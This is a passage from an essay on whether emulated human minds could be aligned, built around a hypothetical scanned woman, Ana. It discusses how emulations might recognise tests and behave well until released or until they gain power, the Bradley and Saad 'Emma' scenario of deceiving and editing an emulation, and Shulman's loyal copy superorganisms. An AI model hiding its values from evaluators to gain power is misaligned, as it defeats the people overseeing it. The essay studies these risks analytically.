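Her friends would probably be even more useful for writing the cases. Her ex-husband may know which subject makes her unreasonable. A colleague who watched her lose the promotion may suspect that she enjoyed fighting for it, and could write a case in which nobody opposes her.

### Testing again after a month

A copy that passes the tests on its first morning may still learn differently from Ana, so the laboratory should repeat them with new cases after the copy has lived for a month. This also partly checks whether the two would agree after reflection.

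Ana will have changed as well, so she has to take the tests again. Ideally, she and the copy would spend the month reading the same reports and arguing with the same people, at the same speed. If the copy runs a thousand times faster, it lives through the month in about 43 minutes. The laboratory would still have to wait the whole month to retest Ana, and would be tempted to skip it.

If Ana has to die for the scan, the researchers can't compare the copy with her afterwards. They could test her several times over the years before the scan and see whether the copy changes by a similar amount, but they couldn't tell whether it changes in the direction she would have.

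A behavioural copy that only follows a prompt may hardly change. Zhang and Ma gave such copies the date and news from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, but this didn't consistently improve their predictions of what people said at the time. Such a copy could look stable only because events don't affect it as they affect the person.

### Three hundred cases without a failure

Suppose the copy gets through 300 held-out cases without going against Ana's firm values. A copy with a failure rate of 1% would do the same about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ cases without a failure, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

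Even then, a copy that makes a million decisions a day could fail on ten thousand of them. To bring the limit down to one in a million, Ana would have to answer about three million cases. At ten minutes each, that would take 57 years of nonstop work.

The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If the researchers write 30 stories and reword each one ten times, they have closer to 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to almost 10%. More importantly, the limit applies only to cases drawn from the same range as those tested. If Ana has a boss in all 300 cases, the researchers can't use the result to distinguish Candid Ana from Defiant Ana.

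The laboratory should therefore put some of its effort into looking for failures, using strange cases and people good at finding weaknesses. This won't give a failure rate, because the cases aren't a random sample, but it is more likely to find the one situation in which the copy hides the readings.

### When the copy knows it is a test

Ana knows this problem from testing water for lead. A building manager who expects her can run the taps beforehand to flush out the lead, so her sample looks clean even though the water the children drink the next day contains more lead.

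Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation could act as its makers wish until they release it, like a prisoner who behaves well to get parole. Ana's emulation would be especially hard to fool, because it would remember agreeing to the scan and perhaps helping to write the test plan. Even if it didn't want to deceive anyone, it might be on its best behaviour, as most people are in an interview.

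The laboratory could give the copy small real jobs and slowly add responsibility. The copy's decisions would then have real consequences, so the laboratory would not have to simulate them. But a copy that was waiting for more power would have a good reason to do small jobs well, even if it did not have the person's values.

A copy may face decisions that no human has faced, such as whether to delete a branch of itself, so there is no human answer to compare with its own. Ana can only guess what she would do, and if the copy disagrees with her guess, the researchers can't tell whether it has lost her values or understands the situation better.

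### Emma

If a copy can recognise tests, the obvious response is to deceive it more thoroughly. The philosophers Bradley and Saad imagine where this leads in a scenario set in 2080, when a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is a composite rather than a copy of any one person, but she becomes conscious and about as capable as a human adult.

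OpenMind tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world, then gives her fake chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. When the engineers dislike a choice she makes, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They make her anxious or afraid whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. She lives through about ten million years of this in just under two calendar years before customers can start giving her work.

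Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways: by how it creates her, destroying earlier versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. The company would have to avoid or justify each of these and show that it hadn't missed others. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a person's is enough to require a justification, since nobody would let an airline impose that much risk on its passengers. They also apply the argument to advanced descendants of today's language models, so it could also apply to a behavioural copy.

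Ana's test plan has the same problem. The easiest way to get 300 independent cases is to start a new copy from the same saved state for each case and delete it afterwards, which may mean killing 300 people. If the laboratory runs one copy through all the cases instead, she will remember the earlier ones and may work out what they are for. Saving the 300 copies rather than deleting them helps only if somebody eventually does something with them.

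Correcting a copy who fails the test is worse, because engineers who edit her until she passes may be brainwashing her. They also spoil the test, since she now passes because of their edits, whether or not she has Ana's values.

Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide pause on systems more advanced than today's until there is a plan for keeping them safe and treating them well. They admit this may be unrealistic, so they also propose narrower bans on designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities, more research on which systems have interests, taxes that discourage mistreatment, and legal protection for systems that may deserve it.

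### Whether safety or consent could justify it

OpenMind could reply that deceiving a few copies seems a minor harm compared with the alternative, in which an untested emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than anyone else might seize power. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders as necessary for their own group. They add that companies that mistreat emulations because a rival would do worse help create the race they fear. OpenMind also can't easily claim self-defence against a danger it chose to create.

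This is a good argument against making Emma. It is less helpful once an emulation exists, because then someone has to choose between testing it, releasing it untested, confining it and switching it off, and none of these is obviously kind. Bradley and Saad agree that safety matters a great deal once such systems exist, and say their argument does not justify creating unaligned ones.

Ana's laboratory also has a reply that OpenMind lacks, because it can ask Ana's permission before copying her, while nobody could ask Emma's before she existed. Ana could agree to some deception, as patients in a drug trial agree that they might get a placebo, and her emulation would remember agreeing.

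Her consent would justify only some of what happens in Emma's story. Unlike a patient in a trial, an emulation who wants to leave may have nowhere to go. If the scan doesn't harm Ana, she may also agree too readily, because she will drive home to her son while somebody else wakes up in the laboratory. Bradley and Saad also warn that a person who consents now may not consent later, especially if the treatment alters their mind.

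A fair agreement might allow a limited number of staged situations, each explained afterward, and rule out deliberate pain, deletion and any edits to the copy's values that she refuses. She could stop the tests, although the laboratory might then refuse to give her any power. These limits would weaken the results, because a copy who has recognized one crisis as staged will suspect the next. If the laboratory can fairly stage only 30 cases and she passes them all, it can rule out only failure rates above about 10%, so it should let her make fewer decisions on her own.

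## Running several copies at once

If Ana's copy does well in small jobs, the laboratory will want more of her. It can start ten branches from one saved state, and at that moment all ten have the same values by any standard. Within months they will disagree, partly because their values have begun to change and partly because branches with identical values can want different things.

### How branches come to disagree

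Suppose the scan left Ana alive. One branch works on water treatment at ordinary speed, and another reads machine learning papers five times faster. Two years later Ana is 48, but the fast branch has lived ten years and is in effect 56. Ten years is nearly as long as the Dutch study of adults' values lasted, and a quarter of its participants reordered their values considerably. The fast branch also spent those years reading technical papers, while Ana spent her two years with her son and working on the city's pipes.

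Her son is only two years older. When the fast branch phones him for an hour, the call lasts five hours for her, and she spends most of it waiting for his next word. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out that a sped-up copy would find conversations more boring. She might still love him but call him less every year.

Speed can also change what a branch chooses even when her values stay the same. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an economist's early essay on a society of copied minds, mentions that interest rates seem smaller to a fast upload, which makes investing less attractive. Money that earns 5% a year earns the fast branch about 1% per year of her own life. Likewise, if a water main takes three years to lay, she waits fifteen years for it. If she and Ana dislike waiting equally, she has more reason than Ana to choose a quick repair that might not last.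 An operator who compared their choices could easily mistake the difference for value drift.

Indexical values cause trouble from the first day. In Hanson's simplest case, the original keeps every unique possession and exclusive tie, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and the copy starts with none of them. That settles who gets Ana's house, but her other branches will still want it. Exchanging favours may help less than one would hope, because a branch who gives up a week to help another remembers losing the week but not the benefit, which only the other branch experienced. If this happens often enough, both could learn to be less generous, even if the favours balance out.

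Hanson also thinks somebody with a million copies would try hard to differ from them, including in values. His evidence is that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, but he gives no source, so this is best treated as a guess.

### Whether a copy would care about its original

Wyeth makes two claims about an emulation's loyalty to the person it was copied from. The first, which he calls weak upload sufficiency, is only that the emulation would care a little about her. The second, strong upload sufficiency, is that it could serve her wishes almost perfectly.

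To show what the weak claim implies, Wyeth imagines an emulation so powerful that nobody can oppose it. It would guard its original, remove dangers to her, and give her protections and privileges chosen with some wisdom. It wouldn't want any successor to take her apart for raw materials, and if one did, that would be the emulation's mistake.

This outcome is good compared with extinction, but the emulation makes all the decisions, so Ana could be safe and comfortable but powerless. The weak claim also covers only the original, so her neighbours would have to rely on whatever concern for strangers the copy had kept.

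Mistreatment is the easiest way to break the bond between an emulation and its original. Wyeth accepts that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and that running one ten thousand times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. He expects a basically competent project to avoid both. That seems fair for one careful laboratory, but a commenter worries about private servers full of emulations whose owners can do anything to them undetected. Unlike mistreated citizens, who can sometimes overthrow their government, those emulations couldn't overthrow their owners. Wyeth answers that good people should aim to be among the early emulations and shape the rules, but this helps only if they get there first. Ana could also make an enemy without mistreating anybody. If the laboratory overworks one of her branches, that branch could blame her because it remembers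 that she signed the consent form.

Rivalry is harder to avoid, because it can arise between two decent people. Wyeth expects that he and his emulation would both care about protecting his family, finding out whether a famous math problem has a solution, and being personally involved in such work. He admits that the last goal is "a bit slippery", since it isn't clear how far the emulation's involvement would satisfy the original. Ana and her branch could sell the house and split the money, but they couldn't settle a dispute over her son that way. The weak claim probably still holds, since divorced parents can fight for years over a child without either wanting the other dead. The strong claim does worse, because an emulation that wants the boy to call *her* his mother is no longer acting purely for Ana.

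Drift weakens the bond further. Wyeth concedes that an emulation would have to keep studying its original even to know what she wants, let alone want it too. He suspects that strong sufficiency usually becomes weak sufficiency, or sometimes something worse.

Wyeth defends the weak claim by saying that he feels protective of himself as he was 10 or 15 years ago, and can't imagine wanting to kill that person. His opponent can imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years of drift, that he would find horrifying. Both are reporting what they can imagine. But a past self is unusually easy to love, because he can't claim the present self's property. And at a thousand times normal speed, an emulation would live through fifteen years in five and a half days, so even if Wyeth's feelings are typical, they are little evidence of how it would feel in its second week.

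### Groups that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that some groups of copies would avoid these quarrels, and that these groups would come to dominate. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Much of the group's advantage comes from its members' willingness to let their operators delete them.

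For each short job, the operators could start a fresh copy from a state saved at peak productivity and delete the copy afterwards, as in Shulman's later talk with Salamon. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The operators could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. An emulation who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape from either scheme.

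The same method could control values. The operators would test a saved state exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, until they knew its loyalties. Every copy would start with those loyalties, and the operators would delete it before experience could change them. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing a police force or an army, which could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival countries could also send mixed teams of copies to inspect each other's weapons, then restore the inspectors to their earlier states so that they remembered no secrets.

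He thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. Some would regard deleting a copy as no worse than losing the memory of one night. A soldier who would die for her country might do it a hundred million times if another copy took up her life each time. Even somebody who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them unselfish towards each other. For example, if Ana is about to become two people and cares about both equally, she will want each to care about the other.

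Shulman's argument that superorganisms would dominate rests on economics. He assumes that emulations are cheap enough to replace human workers, that competition pushes their wages down to the cost of running them, and that no world authority restrains that competition. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for computers. He also makes a military case. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead as easily as it replaces its deleted workers. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied similar reasoning to any intelligent software that can be copied, which would include behavioural copies.

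Hanson disagrees in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Animals, families and companies often enforce shared loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one, and he sees no reason for copying to change this completely. Parts of a large group adapt to different jobs, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values may take a lot of work. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, the group also learns less, because there may be no easy way to combine what its specialists discover. People with different values already cooperate through property, contracts and trade. Copies would need those protections anyway against copies of other people, so using them within the group would take little extra effort.

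A commenter on the same post argues that shared values produce a superorganism only if they are the right ones, since a thousand copies who all put the individual first won't sacrifice themselves for each other. Ana wants to live to see people swim in the river again, so if she were copied exactly ten thousand times, none of the copies would want to be deleted.

Hanson seems right that value sharing needn't spread across the whole world. But the laboratory aims only to keep a few thousand branches loyal to Ana's values, and Shulman's method might do that if its tests were good enough. The danger is that every copy shares whatever the tests miss. Ten thousand copies from one saved state could all hide the same lead reading for the same reason, whereas ten thousand different engineers would make different mistakes.

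### Clans, and who gets copied most

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a society of emulations, which he calls ems. All the copies of one original form a clan. Members trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. The clan borrows money, negotiates wages and answers for its members' debts and crimes. To stay united, clans discourage members from arguing or competing with each other.

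Customers want the best worker available, and copying lets them all hire the same one, so most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Hanson expects their members to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, and to rise early. The first scans destroy the brain and are of people at the peak of their careers, while later ones are of younger people who can learn more. Copies that Hanson calls spurs do most of the work, starting in the morning and ending or retiring by the close of the working day. No one chooses workers by whether the city would trust them. Ana is conscientious, but she defied her employer over the lead readings, and few customers would want many copies of her.

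Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody can improve an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that AI built without a human source is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, rejects Hanson's account of the emulations' psychology. He picked five pages of the book at random and argued on Econlib that most of their predictions fail, mainly because emulations would be robot-like workers who identify with their human owners and wouldn't form clans. If he is right, the owners' values are the ones that matter in this society.

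In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Hanson writes that copies who openly disagree are likely to see themselves more as different people, so clans may discourage open disagreement and play down members' recent opinions. That might keep the peace among Ana's branches, but open argument is also one of the first signs that a branch has changed. Without it, the branches' values could drift a long way before anyone outside the family noticed.

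### How a population changes when nobody does

Who gets copied also changes the values of the whole group. Suppose the laboratory has emulated a hundred different water testers. Ninety-nine of them repeat a doubtful measurement before they sign a report. The other one signs straight away, so she finishes more reports, and the operators, who favour productive workers, let her type multiply 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying. If a type starts with share $p_0$ of the population and grows by a factor of $r$ relative to everyone else in each round, its share after $n$ rounds is

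$$p_n = \frac{p_0 r^n}{p_0 r^n + (1 - p_0)}$$

With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $r = 1.1$, the hasty type makes up about 10% of the population after 25 rounds, 54% after 50 and 93% after 75. If the operators make new copies every week, within a year most of the city's water reports will come from people who sign doubtful readings.

The mix of values in the population has changed, although no emulation has changed her mind. Each has exactly the values of the person she came from, so each would pass the tests that the laboratory ran on Ana's first copy. To notice the change, the researchers would have to test a sample of the whole population or keep count of each original's copies. The same change could happen among Ana's own branches. One slightly careless branch in a hundred is a small problem unless her carelessness makes her look efficient, because she would then be copied more often than the others.

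The calculation assumes that copies inherit their values exactly and that the advantage never shrinks. If the hasty type's mistakes began to cost the laboratory money, the operators might stop favouring her. But they would be responding to the financial loss, and a city can drink bad water for a long time before the laboratory loses any money.

Hanson's 1994 essay describes how wages could have this effect without anybody planning it. A contract lawyer doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and agrees to a copy whenever she thinks its life would be worth living on the wages it could earn. Each new copy pushes wages down a little. Copying continues until wages reach the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because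 copies of those people are the most likely to repay a loan.

Hanson expects selection to favour whatever values bring a line of copies the highest return over the long run. He thinks people who made copies just because they liked having them would become numerous at first and then run short of money. Some of Ana's values might bring a good return, since honest workers attract customers, but her wish to spend an unpaid month checking a poor district's pipes probably wouldn't.

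### Rules for a family of copies

The most direct remedy is to limit copying. The laboratory could give every original the same number of copies, however productive each one is, and the mixture of values would stay roughly the same. It would lose some output, which it may be able to accept. Limits are much harder to maintain across a whole economy. Hanson expects that if one country banned copying, it would just happen elsewhere or in secret, and he would rather tax copies and give the money to those who lose their wages. Shulman fears that a country without limits could grow fast enough to gain a military lead, and that other countries would then drop their own limits.

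Voting would let the branches settle disputes without an owner deciding for them, but somebody has to decide who gets a vote. If each copy has one, a branch can win any election by making enough copies of herself beforehand. Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Speed weighting would also make the fast branch's vote worth five of Ana's, although that branch has drifted furthest. A single vote for each original, shared among all her copies, would remove the incentive to multiply, but Ana and ninety-nine branches who disagree with her would have to agree on how to cast it. Their opinions also aren't independent, because most of the branches would share any blind spot Ana has about her son.

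Merging sounds better than either, because two branches could become one person who remembers both lives, and neither would have to lose. No one knows how to do it. Hanson places it at the end of the period he describes in *The Age of Em*, when engineers understand the brain's large-scale organisation, and treats it only as a variation on the main story. Merging also wouldn't settle a disagreement about values by itself. If one branch has given up meat and the other hasn't, the merged woman will remember good reasons for both choices, and whether she eats meat may depend on the method the engineers used.

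Ana can settle some matters before the split, when she doesn't yet know which branch's life she will have. *Shulman On Superorgs* describes this as a special advantage of copies, who can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. Ana might decide that the original keeps the house and job, that each branch gets some savings and a fixed amount of time on the computers, and that every branch may write to her son but only the original lives with him. She could also decide who is liable for a branch's crimes. Hanson suggests that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, in which case the family might buy insurance.

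An agreement like this protects property and relationships fairly easily, and each branch will remember thinking it was fair. It protects less well against drift, because the fast branch made her promise ten years ago, before she had ever lived alone in a computer, and she may now think she had no idea what she was signing. The fairness of the terms also depends on how unsure Ana really is about which branch she will be. If she expects to be the one who drives home and keeps the house, she may write terms that favor that branch.

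Resetting branches to a saved state does the most to prevent drift, but it also discards the most. A branch restored every evening never runs long enough to change much, but she loses everything she learned that day unless somebody wrote it down. The choice of state also matters, because if the operators save Ana at her most productive, they may save her at a time when she has forgotten about her son and the people who drink the water.

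Whether a reset wrongs the branch depends partly on one's view of survival. Hanson compares losing a copy to being too drunk to remember a party, and in *The Age of Em* most ems see a short-lived copy as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. If, as Parfit thinks, psychological links are what matter, a branch who loses an afternoon loses very little, because nearly everything about her continues in the woman who starts again from that morning. But if that woman is somebody else, the branch stops existing rather than waking up with a gap in her memory. The comparison to a party also works only for short periods, because a branch who has lived for ten years has friends and plans that the saved Ana has never heard of.

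Her agreement that morning matters, but it matters less if she begs them to stop in the afternoon. Who was asked also matters, because if employers mostly copy people who don't mind being deleted, nearly every emulation will say that deletion is fine. Their agreement will then be evidence of how employers chose whom to copy.

A gentler rule would let branches retire instead. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a branch slowed to a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much as one running at human speed. She would keep her memories and her changed values, but would have little influence over a world that moved a thousand times faster than she did. The laboratory could still use short resets for hour-long jobs if it set the time of each reset in advance and never used one to end an argument. Otherwise it could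 reset a branch whenever she found a dangerous lead reading and insisted on publishing it, and she would start the next day knowing nothing about it.

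## Making a copy more intelligent

Ten branches of Ana can test more water than one, but none of them can understand anything that she couldn't. Somebody has to enhance them before they can build an AGI or become one. The laboratory could run her faster, set many copies to work on one question, give her better tools, or alter the brain model itself. It would be wise to try these in that order, because only the last changes Ana herself rather than her circumstances.

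### How fast an emulation could run

Much of the older writing on emulation assumes that emulations would run at a thousand times human speed or more. A 2026 estimate puts the limit for early emulations at about five times human speed, assuming ordinary AI chips and the more detailed of two neuron models that Zanichelli and colleagues considered in their 2025 report.

The computer has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of Ana's life, and all the chips have to exchange results before any of them can start the next update. If she runs at $N$ times human speed, the time available for each update is

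$$t = \frac{100}{N}\ \text{microseconds}$$

Storing her synapses takes the memory of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip holds around 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each update has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. Adding chips would give each one less arithmetic to do, but at a hundred times human speed an update would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a single message takes to cross the network and return.

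Custom chips or a simpler but still faithful neuron model could raise the limit. But five may be optimistic, because the Fudan University simulation used much simpler neurons and still took about two minutes to compute each simulated second.

At five times human speed, Ana lives through a year in 73 days, and each hour of her thinking costs about $8,000. She could finish a degree in hydrology quickly, but if she couldn't follow a proof after fifty years at normal speed, she still couldn't follow it after ten years at this one.

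Speeding her up doesn't change her brain's wiring, so any change in her values must come from her experiences, such as the fast branch's long waits. After a few months of waiting for her supervisor's answers, she may stop asking him questions, which would matter a great deal to a city.

The laboratory could get around the speed limit by distillation, which means training a smaller, faster network to imitate the emulation. This might work for a few seconds of her behaviour, but nobody knows whether it would capture how her beliefs develop over months or years. The training data for that might have to come from running the emulation through years of her life. The result would again be a behavioural copy, trained on a far richer record than emails because engineers can record every simulated neuron. The laboratory would still have to test its values from the beginning.

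### Many Anas and one question

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has made two proposals for getting better judgement out of a mind that nobody has improved. His 2012 proposal is a form of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value instead of a list of values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes how it works. Engineers write down a mathematical model of one human brain and specify surroundings in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the brain finally settles on. *Indirect decision theory* puts the general idea in one line, which for Ana and a possible world $w$ would be

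$$U(w) = \text{how good Ana would judge } w \text{ to be after ideal reflection}$$

The AI then picks the action with the highest expected value of $U$.

The definition fixes an answer even if nobody simulates Ana's centuries of thought, just as "the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$" fixes a number that no one can count. The hope is that a capable AI could estimate what Ana would conclude. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claims that, as far as he knows, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling an AI.

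Ana has never been alone for more than a week, and three hundred years with only a computer might leave her wise, mad, or devoted to a private religion. If she has companions, they could push each other into strange conclusions. Engineers can add precautions, but anyone who can already imagine her reflection going wrong has a reason not to *define* her values as whatever it leads her to conclude.

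Christiano's later proposal does not require the person to live a long life. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person who can question a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had such a machine herself. The name HCH is also recursive, since its final H stands for the whole phrase.

Suppose someone asks Ana whether the city should dig up its lead pipes or treat the water so that the pipes corrode less. She puts ten smaller questions to the machine, about things like corrosion and where young children live. In effect ten more Anas answer them, each with ten questions of her own. In the ideal version this never has to stop. If it stops after four rounds, the number of Anas who have worked on the problem is

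$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 = 11{,}111$$

The copies of Ana have together done more than five years' work, but each has worked for only an hour, which is too short for her values to drift. Christiano called HCH the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also said it was pretty problematic.

HCH can lose Ana's values by splitting questions into parts. A copy of Ana four rounds down might be asked for the cheapest lining for a steel pipe without being told that people will drink from it. If she had known, she would have objected to the lining. The copy above her can explain the purpose of each question, but then every copy spends more of her hour reading.

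Another danger is that Ana will choose answers by how convincing they are. If she asks ten copies for an argument and passes on the best one, and the copies have done the same, the final argument will have been selected from thousands for how well it persuades Ana. It may be true, but it may also persuade her because of her blind spot about her son.

Cost is another problem for HCH. At $8,000 an hour, 11,111 emulated Anas would cost about $89 million per question. A laboratory would probably use cheap behavioural copies instead, and every copy would have the same gaps.

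Some insights also take more than an hour to reach. Ana came to distrust her department over several years, through small disappointments that she couldn't have written down for a successor. HCH prevents her from drifting by ruling out that kind of learning.

### Tools that she can check

People already make themselves more capable with tools, from written notes to software that checks proofs. Ana understands a tool, in the sense used here, if she knows what it leaves out and can check its answers another way. She can easily understand a program that ranks streets by how many cases of lead poisoning each dollar would prevent, because she can read the formula and recalculate the results for a few streets by hand.

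Even a tool like this can change what she cares about. In her first month she overrules it to visit an old man who is afraid of his tap water, though his lead levels are low. By her second year she no longer makes such visits, because the program gives fear a weight of zero and she has got used to judging cases the way it does. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes this happening to people who adopt a simplified measure, such as a step count or a grade average, and let it replace the richer goal they started with. Nobody deceives them, and they usually understand the measure well.

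A tool Ana doesn't understand is worse. If a language model drafts her decisions and she signs nearly all of them after a glance, the city is relying on whatever values the developer gave the model.

The laboratory can at least test for this easily, by taking Ana's tools away for a week and giving her cases like those she decided before she had the tools. If she visits the old man again, the tools were steering her; otherwise, she has changed.

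### Changing the mind itself

The methods so far leave the scanned brain model unchanged, but the engineers could also edit it. They might let Ana hold more in mind at once, change her update rules so that she learns from fewer examples, or add simulated cortex. Of the four methods, only this one might let her understand something she could never have understood before, so a laboratory that wants a true superintelligence will be under pressure to use it.

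Intelligence isn't separate from the brain's other functions. The processes that help Ana remember a formula also help her remember an insult. If she learns twice as much from each experience, one humiliating meeting may affect her as much as two do now. She forgave her ex-husband partly by forgetting exactly what he said, so she may find it harder to forgive him if she never forgets anything.

An experiment on mice shows how hard it is to tell an improvement from a side effect. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between neurons. The mice did better on several tests of learning and memory. Two years later, Wei and colleagues found that mice with the same change also reacted more strongly to lasting, inflammatory pain, although they reacted normally to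 brief pain. The researchers who made the original mice replied with an article titled *Do "smart" mice feel more pain, or are they just better learners?* Perhaps the mice were better at remembering which paw hurt. Unlike a mouse, Ana could try to explain which it was, but she would be using the altered brain to do it.

Newly added cortex has no memories, so it has to learn from something, and its signals will then influence the parts of her brain that came from the scan. If the engineers train it until she solves harder problems, they will again be favouring ability over values.

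If an edit went wrong, the laboratory could restore Ana from a saved state, but the edited Ana could object, as any branch could object to being reset.

### What changes in patients' brains have done to them

Nobody has enhanced a person in this way, but in some medical cases a drug, an electrode or an injury has changed part of a person's brain and left most of their memory and reasoning intact.

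In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine, and some patients then develop impulse-control disorders. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* lists the main forms as compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating, repeated so often that they interfere with daily life. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) examined 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 on agonists, 15.4% had signs of such a disorder, compared with 6.9% of the 217 who weren't. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking the drugs.

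If the drugs caused the whole difference, they affected about one patient in twelve. But doctors chose who got them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016), specialists in Shanghai interviewed possible cases to confirm them and found only 9 among 217 patients. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* used a questionnaire in southern Brazil and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found them in about 45% of responses. The Brazilian and European studies both link the symptoms to agonists. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking the drugs, which hints that the effect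 can wear off.

It isn't obvious that these patients' values changed. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it still values his savings. He has lost some control over what he does, and a copy of Ana in the same state would probably admit this. A patient who throws himself into a new hobby and thinks his family is overreacting is closer to a change in values. The drugs don't make patients generally more intelligent, so these studies can't show what greater intelligence does, but they make it hard to believe that an engineer could adjust the brain's learning signals without affecting motivation.

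Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a small region of the brain, has produced more dramatic cases. *Manipuleerbare wilsbekwaamheid* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man whose Parkinson's left him bedridden without stimulation. With it he could move, but he was manic and reckless with money. His doctors switched the stimulator off, judged him competent to decide, and asked which life he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric ward. His choice meets the standard of prior endorsement, because he accepted the mania while he was calm, but most people would still hesitate to say that his values had survived.

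How often stimulation alters personality is less clear. Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes*, interviewed patients before surgery and again up to a year later. Six of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, while ten of 23 carers thought the patient's had. This suggests that the people around Ana might notice a change that she missed. But the study is small, and patients who can suddenly walk again have reasons to behave differently regardless of which part of the brain is stimulated. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* and concluded that philosophers had built a large debate on very little direct evidence.

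Injury to the front of the brain gives the clearest evidence on moral judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect decisions with emotion (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007). Participants considered moral dilemmas, some of which involved doing something terrible to one person to save several, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group of hidden villagers. The six patients approved of such acts much more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. They answered less emotional moral questions much like everyone else.

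A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, might say that the patients got these dilemmas right. So if an enhanced Ana became more willing to sacrifice one person for five, the laboratory might not be able to tell from her answers alone whether she had thought it through more carefully or the new tissue had weakened a connection to her fear and pity. Engineers would have to look at how she reached her answers.

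Intelligence also doesn't guarantee that a person can manage their own life. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described a man known as EVR, who had surgery to remove a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he went bankrupt and lost his job and his marriage. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about moral problems on paper, so exams would not have revealed his difficulties in daily life.

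These patients had lost tissue rather than gained it. Other studies compare healthy people of differing ability. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used data on 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at ten tended to hold more liberal and less traditional views at thirty, partly because they had gained more qualifications. Intelligence seems to have little to do with kindness. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022), a review covering more than 160,000 people, found a modest correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and openness to new ideas, and almost none between intelligence and agreeableness, the trait that includes sympathy for others.

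But a difference between two people doesn't show what would happen to one of them if she became cleverer. The bright children also had different parents, schools and friends. Schooling is perhaps the closest thing to a general enhancement tried on a large scale. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each extra year raises test scores by one to five IQ points. But schools also teach children what to admire, so if their values change along with their scores, we can't tell whether the higher scores caused the change. The enhancement the laboratory plans may also be much larger than the whole range of human ability.

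### Why a smarter Ana might keep her values

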